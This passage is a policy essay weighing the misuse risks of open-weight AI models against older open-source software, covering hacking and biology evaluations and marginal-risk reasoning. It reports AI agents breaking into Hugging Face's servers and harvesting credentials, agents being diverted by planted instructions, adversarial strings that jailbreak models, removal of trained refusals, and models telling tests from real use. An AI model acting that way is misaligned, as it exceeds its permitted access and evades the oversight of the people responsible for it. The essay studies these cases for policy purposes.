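Some of the chatbots that criminals sell to one another appear to run on open-weight models. WormGPT, which its seller advertised in 2023 as a tool for writing fraudulent emails, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services sold under the same name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok. Sellers evidently expect a market for these services,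 but their existence doesn't show that buyers stole more money than they would have otherwise.

### Cyberattacks

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than a hundred experts contributed, states that powerful downloadable models "are implicated in many misuse incidents" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Investigators have publicly tied few cyberattacks to specific open-weight models, and open release made little difference to some of those attacks.

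In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware in emails to government offices and named it LameHug. Most malware carries its commands with it, but LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting information and documents. The team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The model's identity is clear because its name was in the code. But LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. A competent programmer could also have written the commands in advance.

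In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks, with help from commercial AI services. The attacker relied on weak passwords, not new vulnerabilities. A security researcher who examined the attacker's server found that the attacker had used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's closed model Claude. It is hard to say how much either model contributed to the harm.

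In August 2025 the security company ESET announced, to much publicity, that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and not part of an attack.

Misuse of open-weight models is probably more common than these cases suggest. When hackers use a closed model, its developer can find them in its logs. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Nobody keeps such logs when attackers run a model on their own computers, so investigators learn about the misuse only if the attacker leaves files behind, as the firewall attacker did.

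### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what a model could do after someone retrained it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the model themselves. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

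They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology questions, using specialist data and a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles from public competitions. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and, in biology, with human experts.

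OpenAI's own four biology tests included questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often only slightly, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

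The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Every model scored zero on five simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI judges such results against a threshold it calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already placed o3 below the threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

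The method is much better than counting refusals, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses. Their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more capability out of the model. They also did not train the other open-weight models this way, which probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. Most importantly, they warn that if each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison while capabilities gradually reach a dangerous level.

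### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the public testing of open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI tested how easily an outsider could turn DeepSeek models against their users. It ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. This weakness endangers the people who run the model, much like a vulnerability in a browser.

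Later tests showed general ability rising rapidly. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. By the summer, the agencies were most concerned about hacking.

The UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) begins with a test on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The agencies gave the model each vulnerability and measured how far it got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight hacking model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of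 the attacker's choice. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

The second test was a simulated company network of about twenty computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack without human help in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards blocked none of them. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network unless it received hints. OpenAI had built different networks, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but open-weight models have clearly become better at this kind of attack.

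Open-weight models then caught up with the closed models of mid-2026 within months. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next open-weight model did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one of these networks Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Neither model finished the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about 42 dollars.

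### Why a test score is not a probability of harm

A model that completes one simulated attack in ten does not have a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a real company. The harm to expect in a year is roughly

H = N × p × D

where N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage from a success. A test gives information about p under the conditions of the test. It gives none about how many people want to attack, and very little about the damage they would do.

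UK AISI and CAISI let Kimi K3 start inside the network, which they had built with a path to the end, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. That finding is serious, but the test doesn't show whether the model could break in from outside or succeed against active defenders.

How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on the setting. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on a private computer can keep trying, and can afford to at 42 dollars per success. Someone attacking a live network may alert its defenders at the first failure, which would make the other nine attempts much less useful. Wallace and colleagues, who make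 the same distinction, estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional hacking puzzles. That many tries might be feasible in private but would deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

A test score can also be too low, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, with new tools or further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability.

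### What a biological attack takes besides information

The gap between a model's test score and real harm is greatest in biology. Wallace and colleagues' questions cover five stages: planning, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. A chatbot can help with planning and answer questions about the other stages, but it can't supply the organism, the equipment or the practical skill. An attacker also has to evade suppliers who check their customers, including companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and avoid being infected or arrested during months of work.

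Past attacks suggest that these obstacles are substantial. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents. Nobody is known to have died from those attempts, and the cult killed people with a chemical weapon instead. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the material and the skill.

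One experiment has measured whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use leading chatbots, and the rest could use only the internet. In the chatbot group 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

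This is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is little evidence about people with some scientific training, who may lack only a particular piece of knowledge, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. The Singapore Consensus reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

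### Intensity compared with older software

| | Earlier open-source software | Open-weight models so far | Open-weight models, if the forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Hundreds of millions of devices potentially exposed by Log4Shell alone | Unknown; at least thousands of women and girls depicted without consent | Victims of frequent automated hacking; possibly whole populations in an epidemic |
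| Money lost | No total; one federal department spent 33,000 hours repairing Log4j | No total; most fraud cannot be tied to a model | Potentially far more than from any earlier fault |
| Lives at risk | Few known deaths, mostly indirect | None firmly attributed to an open-weight model | Mass casualties in a successful biological attack |
| Reversibility | Operators can patch the software but cannot recover stolen data | Victims cannot erase the images, nor developers recall the weights | None for the dead; hacked organisations can partly recover |

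Older open-source software has so far affected more people than open-weight models have. Heartbleed and Log4Shell put a large part of the internet at risk within days, and no misuse of an open-weight model comes close to that reach, though most owners of a vulnerable server or device came to no known harm. The documented cyberattacks with open-weight models look comparable to ordinary cybercrime, and the firewall break-ins were far smaller than the botnets that hijacked millions of Linux devices. There isn't enough evidence to compare the two on fraud.

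Recorded deaths linked to open-source software or open-weight models are rare and hard to attribute. American prosecutors linked six overdose deaths to drugs from Silk Road, an online market hidden by the open-source software Tor. In February 2025, a sixteen-year-old in Kentucky died by suicide after extortionists sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself, but the model they used has not been publicly identified.

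Sexual imagery is the one area where the present harm from open-weight models is clearly worse than the harm from earlier open-source software. People could already fake such pictures with photo editors, but each convincing one took skill and time. Now a stranger can download a model and produce as many as he likes of a particular woman or child. A company affected by Heartbleed could replace its keys and carry on, but a victim such as Olivia has no equivalent remedy. For each victim, the harm is more severe and lasting than almost anything caused by Linux, Android or the browsers, though there are probably far fewer victims than people exposed by faults in that software.

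The broader claim that open-weight models are more dangerous than any earlier open technology still rests on forecasts. The forecast about hacking requires less extrapolation. A model that anyone can download already completes attacks on defended test networks for the price of a dinner, though it is uncertain how well it does against human defenders who respond to the attack. The biological forecast assumes that better answers from models will lead to successful laboratory work, which no experiment has yet demonstrated. It matters mainly because a single success could kill more people than all the faults in open-source software combined.

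## How much of that harm does open release add?

Some of the harm people do with open-weight models would have happened without them. Forgers made fake nude photographs long before Stable Diffusion, and hackers broke into companies long before DeepSeek. A government that restricts open weights can hope to prevent only the part that would not have happened anyway. Researchers call this part marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, software and other means already pose. If H is the harm to expect in a year (attempts × chance of success × average damage), then

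marginal risk = H(with the release) − H(without it)

The harm with an open release and the harm without it are both hard to estimate, and only one can ever be observed. An analyst also has to decide which tools people would have without the release. They might have only search engines and older software, or today's closed models as well, or every open-weight model that people have already downloaded. People who disagree about open models have often chosen different comparisons without saying so.

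### Six steps, applied to hacking and sexual images

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapts a procedure from computer security. An analyst (1) describes the threat and the likely attackers, (2) estimates the risk that exists without open models, (3) lists the defences already in place, (4) looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, (5) judges how easily new defences could counter any added risk, and (6) states the uncertainties and assumptions. The 25 authors are mostly academics, but they include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, all of which had an interest in open release.

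Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two cases, starting with software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states (1). They already had good tools, such as Metasploit and "fuzzers", which bombard a program with odd inputs until it crashes, and an attacker needs only one hole while a defender has to close them all (2). Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report faults, and use several layers of protection in case one failed (3). In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in finding vulnerabilities with open-weight models. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer, because a request to find a fault looks the same whether it comes from a thief or the program's owner (4). Language models were already helping defenders, for example by extending a popular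 fuzzer to more code (5). They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them (6).

For sexual images made without consent, they reached the opposite conclusion and called the marginal risk of open models considerable. The typical attackers were individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who targeted people they knew as well as celebrities (1). There was already plenty of this abuse before open-weight image models, and by 2020 one Telegram bot using cruder technology had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women (2). Social media companies could take the pictures down, with help from a nonprofit that coordinates removals, but the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread (3). With open models, users could also fine-tune a model to depict a particular person,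 and people with no skill could then use it, whereas a closed provider can at least try to block such requests (4). Stopping the spread of the base models was hopeless, since many of them run on a phone, but action against the specially tuned versions was feasible (5). People will go on misusing the old models whatever safeguards future ones have (6).

The second analysis has held up well. In 2025 Civitai removed models of real people, the kind of action recommended in step 5, and the downloaded copies stayed in circulation, as predicted in step 6. Step 4 of the first analysis has held up poorly, because open-weight models have now completed simulated attacks in government tests. That analysis's conclusion now depends much more on the assumption that defenders have better tools.

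Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. Evidence for marginal risk was lacking in 2024 partly because the research had not been done.

### The American government's answer in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The report concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted, but did not rule out a need for them in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one.

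NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. By this standard, NTIA thought the added risk from hacking was unclear and probably varied with the method of attack and the attacker's skill. It thought that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

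The report was much firmer on abuse imagery. It found that open models had increased the risk over both closed models and older technology, because they let people produce more images faster. But the models with the best-documented harm were outside the report's formal scope, because the president's order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make child sexual abuse imagery, has 860 million.

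NTIA itself pointed out the most serious weakness in a policy of waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come only after its release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

Since then, hacking has ceased to be a speculative risk, and several companies have tightened their safeguards against biological misuse. In 2024 NTIA also said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. The government now has CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. Such testing partly solves the problem of late evidence, but only if the developer cooperates or testers can use the model online before the release. US policymakers debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

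The tests show what the models can do, which makes the case for restriction stronger than it was in 2024. But no one has measured how many attacks would have failed if the attackers had been forced to use something else, and NTIA's three conditions require that number.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The comparison with closed models depends heavily on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026, up slightly from Epoch AI's estimate of three months in October 2025. The average gap on the index was eight points, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

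Mozilla used a different measure. The evaluator METR records how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's results and found that closed models doubled this length every 5.5 months and trailed by about 4.4 months were the open ones. A lag of that size implies that the best closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long:

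2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Open-weight models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla does not forecast this. It describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", narrowing when a strong open-weight model appears and widening again at the next closed launch.

Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

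| Who estimated it | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but in all of them the lag is well under a year. In December 2026, the British institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June, a lag in the same range.

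### Why a shorter lag cuts both ways

If an open-weight model is only slightly weaker than the closed ones, releasing it adds little to what people can already do. A criminal who can get the same help from a closed model gains mainly privacy and freedom from refusals by using the open one. How much these advantages matter depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work well, because researchers have removed some of them through the fine-tuning services that closed providers sell.

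A short lag between closed and open-weight models also leaves less time to prepare. NTIA calls this interval a "policymaking runway", and defenders use it too. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of fault in web servers, and operators need six months to find and patch it in their own. If open-weight models take a year to catch up, operators will have patched their servers well before anyone can use an unmonitored model to attack them. If open-weight models take only four months, the servers will be exposed for two months.

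Both effects matter in hacking, where attackers and defenders compete and a head start is valuable. They matter much less where an offender needs only a fixed level of ability. A three-year-old image model can still produce a convincing fake nude, however good the newest closed model is. Similarly, if a certain level of help is enough for a biological attack, the danger begins when open-weight models reach that level, and better closed models don't remove the danger unless they improve vaccines or detection.

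This is a problem for proposals that scale scrutiny to how far an open model lags behind the closed frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those that equal it, and lighter measures for those well below it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself. Its sliding scale suits hacking but could mislead for biology, because a model "well below the frontier" in 2028 may be stronger than anything available today. The framework partly addresses this with fixed red lines, which suspend a release regardless of where the frontier is. It also sets a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open-weight models than in closed ones, on the grounds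 that nobody can monitor or restrict an open-weight model after release.

A developer can also lengthen the lag deliberately. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security firms examine GLM-5.3, then offered it through a paid interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. This gave defenders some of the head start they would have had from a slower competitor.

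### Small additions that accumulate

OpenAI's warning about a series of slightly more capable models applies to the marginal-risk approach as a whole. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues similarly object that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one.

Small increases in harm from individual releases can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year and succeed 20 times. Ten open-weight models are then released, and each adds two successes a year. The first release raises the total from 20 to 22, and its developer can truthfully say that 998 of the 1,000 attempts would have had the same result without it. The tenth developer can say the same about its own model. After the tenth release, 40 attempts succeed each year, twice as many as at the start.

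Later releases look less harmful than early ones when each is compared with the total just before it. The first adds 10 per cent to the existing harm, while the tenth, which takes the total from 38 to 40, adds only about 5 per cent. A rule that allowed any release adding no more than 10 per cent would allow all ten. It would also allow all ten if each added the full 10 per cent, which would bring successes to 52.

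The illustration also assumes that attempts stay at 1,000, which is probably too low. If they doubled as well, successes would reach 80. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI had raised the total risk in seven. More attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage all contributed, and none dominated. The study covers AI in general, not open weights, and its authors advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

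The mechanism depends on a baseline that moves, and developers do use one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares measuring a new model against a world without modern AI with measuring it against the most dangerous models already available. It found that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and argues that developers should not excuse a new model by pointing to unsafe models already in circulation.

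A moving baseline is still the correct one for some decisions. Nobody can recall the first nine models, so if officials block the tenth, they prevent two successful attacks, not twenty, and should weigh those two against what would be lost by blocking it. NTIA built this reasoning into its third condition, although it added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. But an official who only asks what the next release adds will never have a reason to stop approving releases. Officials also need the fixed baseline to see how much risk has built up and to decide whether to spend more on defence or agree on a limit before the next ten releases.

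Harm also doesn't have to accumulate with each release, because defenders can use the same models. If each release also helped them stop one attack that would have succeeded, the total would reach 30 instead of 40. If it helped them stop three, the total would fall. Tse and colleagues make their thresholds depend on how well defended a society is, so releasing the same model may be acceptable in one society and not in another. Nobody has measured the defensive effect well enough to subtract it from the harm that releases add.

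### Harm from closed models

Closed models have also done harm. NTIA notes that the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 came from a closed model. So did the cloned voice of President Biden used in phone calls that January that discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting. Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude, though open-weight models were freely available. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents intruded into Hugging Face. That case is the strongest evidence against equating closed with safe, because OpenAI had all the control over its models that closed release is meant to preserve.

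Smith and colleagues cite research arguing that many harms come less from a model's openness than from how capable and widely available it is. This is persuasive for the political deepfake and much of the hacking. If a closed service can do the same thing, withholding weights only changes which tool the offender uses.

Harm from closed models reduces the marginal risk of open ones only when the closed model is a real substitute. For many makers of child abuse imagery it isn't, because they fear that the operator of a cloud service would identify them. Open and closed models also differ in what can be done after misuse is discovered. A company that finds criminals or its own agents misusing a closed model can close accounts, read its logs and change the model for everyone. These powers did not prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face, so they are less effective as prevention than closed developers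 tend to claim, and more useful for stopping further attacks.

### Would the test have worked for Linux?

Officials applying the six steps to Linux in 1991 would have found the question of intentional misuse easy. Commercial Unix systems already did what Torvalds's kernel did, and did it better, so a criminal gained only a lower price. Firefox in 2004 would have been just as easy to assess, since most people already had Microsoft's browser and a fraudster had no use for a second one. Both projects would rightly have passed on intentional misuse before release.

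The officials would still have missed most of what mattered later. The framework covers deliberate misuse, so it would have left out accidental vulnerabilities, which caused much of the harm from open-source software. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot deal with unforeseen risks, and in 1991 nobody was thinking of internet-connected cameras. The Mirai botnet hijacked hundreds of thousands of them 25 years later. The officials would have missed the benefits too. Dahlgren (2024) observes in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* that Linux-derived systems now run American warships, army smartphones and missile-warning satellites. Kapoor and colleagues say they do not offer a way to weigh benefits against risks.

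Open-weight models have more in common with two harder cases, Metasploit and encryption. Security experts still disagree about whether Metasploit has helped attackers or defenders more, so a review before its release could hardly have settled the question. Encryption did get a kind of official review. The American government judged it dangerous enough to restrict exports during the Cold War, then later lifted the restrictions. Dahlgren points out that the same technology now protects online banking and a digital economy worth trillions of dollars. The threat was real, since criminals and hostile states do use encryption, but officials had no way to estimate the value of online trade that did not yet exist.

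## Is the harm different in kind from that of earlier software?

Harm from faults occurs when a program or model does something its user did not intend, as when OpenSSL leaked private keys to strangers. Harm from use occurs when it does what a malicious user wants, as when an image model produces a nude picture of a classmate. A review of Linux in 1991 would have looked for criminal uses and missed the vulnerabilities. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, Cable and Black make nearly the same distinction between faults and use for CISA, based on whether whoever runs a model seeks the harm or wants to prevent it.

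The distinction between faults and deliberate misuse matters because it predicts who will install a fix. A hospital that runs a faulty model will install one if it can, but a blackmailer has no reason to switch to a version that blocks blackmail.

### Why disclosing a danger may repair nothing

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can take over Firefox. She tells Mozilla privately, Mozilla writes a patch, and most copies of the browser install it automatically. The users are the people at risk, so they have good reason to accept the patch. She can then publish the details with little danger, and other programmers can learn from the mistake.

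Now suppose she finds that an open-weight model can write programs that break into Firefox. The model is working properly, and its developer cannot remove the ability without also taking it away from Mozilla's engineers, who would use it to find and fix the same holes. During a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, the security expert Katie Moussouris likewise saw no fix that would leave such a model equally useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Criminals would also learn which model to download if the discovery were published.

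Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave an early and full account of this difference. They accept that openness has served software well, but doubt that it will do the same for the most capable models. They rely on Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's five questions for judging whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Would each side have obtained the knowledge anyway? Can they understand and apply it? How many people will work on a defence? Does an effective fix exist? How hard is it to get everyone to adopt the fix?

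Publishing a fault in ordinary software is usually the better choice, because attackers would probably have found it themselves, a patch normally removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Seger and colleagues expect this to change as AI models become more capable. An attacker who has a model's weights can strip out safeguards and train in new abilities. Deleting one line of code was enough to remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Researchers often cannot tell which part of a model causes a bad behaviour, and their fixes tend to reduce the behaviour without eliminating it.

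Their best point is that a browser update makes the browser safer for the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the old version, and perhaps to keep quiet about its flaws.

Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and acknowledge that people often fail to patch ordinary open-source software, as happened on a huge scale with Log4j. Part of the contrast they draw also comes from comparing software faults, which attackers exploit against the software's users, with the misuse of models by their own users. Misuse of a model is better compared with misuse of a program.

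The argument from disclosure also leaves out repairs to things other than the model. If a model can find a hole in Firefox, Mozilla can patch Firefox even though nobody can patch the model. Cable and Black recommend defending against hacking in this way, by building software that withstands the common kinds of attack, whoever launches them. This approach doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a fake nude, because she has nothing to patch.

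### Programs that do harm when they work

People used software to do harm long before open-weight models existed. Ransomware locks victims' files with encryption that works exactly as its designers intended. Tor hides drug dealers and dissidents in the same way, so no patch could have excluded only the dealers. Metasploit is designed to break into computers.

Cable and Black report a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Cable and Black infer that society can also benefit from open AI tools that help both attackers and defenders. The consensus deserves some weight because these specialists deal with the attacks. But many of them also use the tools for a living, and the record of older dual-use tools is mixed.

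### Models that fail people who mean well

A programmer may ask a model for a login page and receive code with a vulnerability in it. An employer may use a model to sort job applications without knowing that it marks down one ethnic group. Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, much as thousands of products inherited the fault in Log4j. Cable and Black think these harms deserve as much attention as deliberate abuse, and expect them to be easier to prevent because whoever runs the model wants to prevent them.

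Some failures are hard to classify because they are vulnerabilities from the company's point of view but useful to a malicious user. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked against the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

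The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is also hard to classify. The harm came from a fault, since nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break in. But the victim was another company, and the agents' actions resembled an ordinary criminal hack.

### Five candidate differences

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable models, taken from Kapoor and colleagues: more people can get the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor its use. Linux also has all five. These properties distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, so any difference from older open-source software must come from something else.

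| Candidate difference | Linux | Browser | Security-testing tool (Metasploit) | Capable open-weight model | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Runs almost any program, but somebody has to write it | Shows pages and runs web apps | Tests and breaks into computers | Writes, programs and answers questions in most fields | Yes, in degree |
| Replacing skill the user lacks | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, for the attacks in its collection | Yes for hacking and fake images; unproven for laboratory work | Yes, in degree |
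| Acting autonomously | Follows fixed instructions | Follows fixed instructions | Runs scripts that people wrote in advance | Chooses its own next steps when run as an agent | Yes, a large difference of degree |
| Safety that depends on trained refusals | No | No | No | Partly, until someone removes them | Yes, this is new |
| Harm to third parties | Yes, through hijacked devices | Sometimes, in the same way | Yes | Yes | No |

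Linux is in one sense more general than any model, since it can run the model along with other programs. But a thief who installs Linux still has to find or write a program to steal with, while a model can write that program for the thief.

Metasploit, an open-source collection of exploits, already let people carry out attacks they could not have devised themselves. But the collection is finite and public, so defenders can patch each vulnerability it targets. A capable model may produce an attack on a vulnerability that nobody has catalogued.

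Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers this supply of skill the central danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that people able to cause mass death rarely want to. Someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill cannot do the science. A model that guides the loner step by step would remove that barrier. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The randomised trial with novices in a laboratory found no such gain, though it tested only part of the work. Amodei thinks the best objection is that few malicious people would have the patience for a process lasting months, but he is unwilling to rely on it.

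Older malicious software could also act without supervision. The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself, but it used the same vulnerability everywhere, and one patch closed it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face combined several methods. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset, gained control of a machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The agents ran on closed models, but open-weight models have since completed long attacks on test networks.

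Trained refusals have no real counterpart in earlier open-source software. Linux checks passwords and file permissions on behalf of the machine's owner, and its developers never promised that it would stop working for a criminal owner. Developers of open-weight models do train them to refuse some users, but releasing the weights gives those users the means to undo the training. Once someone has undone it, the model's safety depends on who uses it, as Metasploit's does.

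### The open letter and Amodei's reply

If a tool serves both sides, the harm depends partly on which side gains more from it. American companies argued publicly about this in July 2026, while federal officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose movement now supports most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

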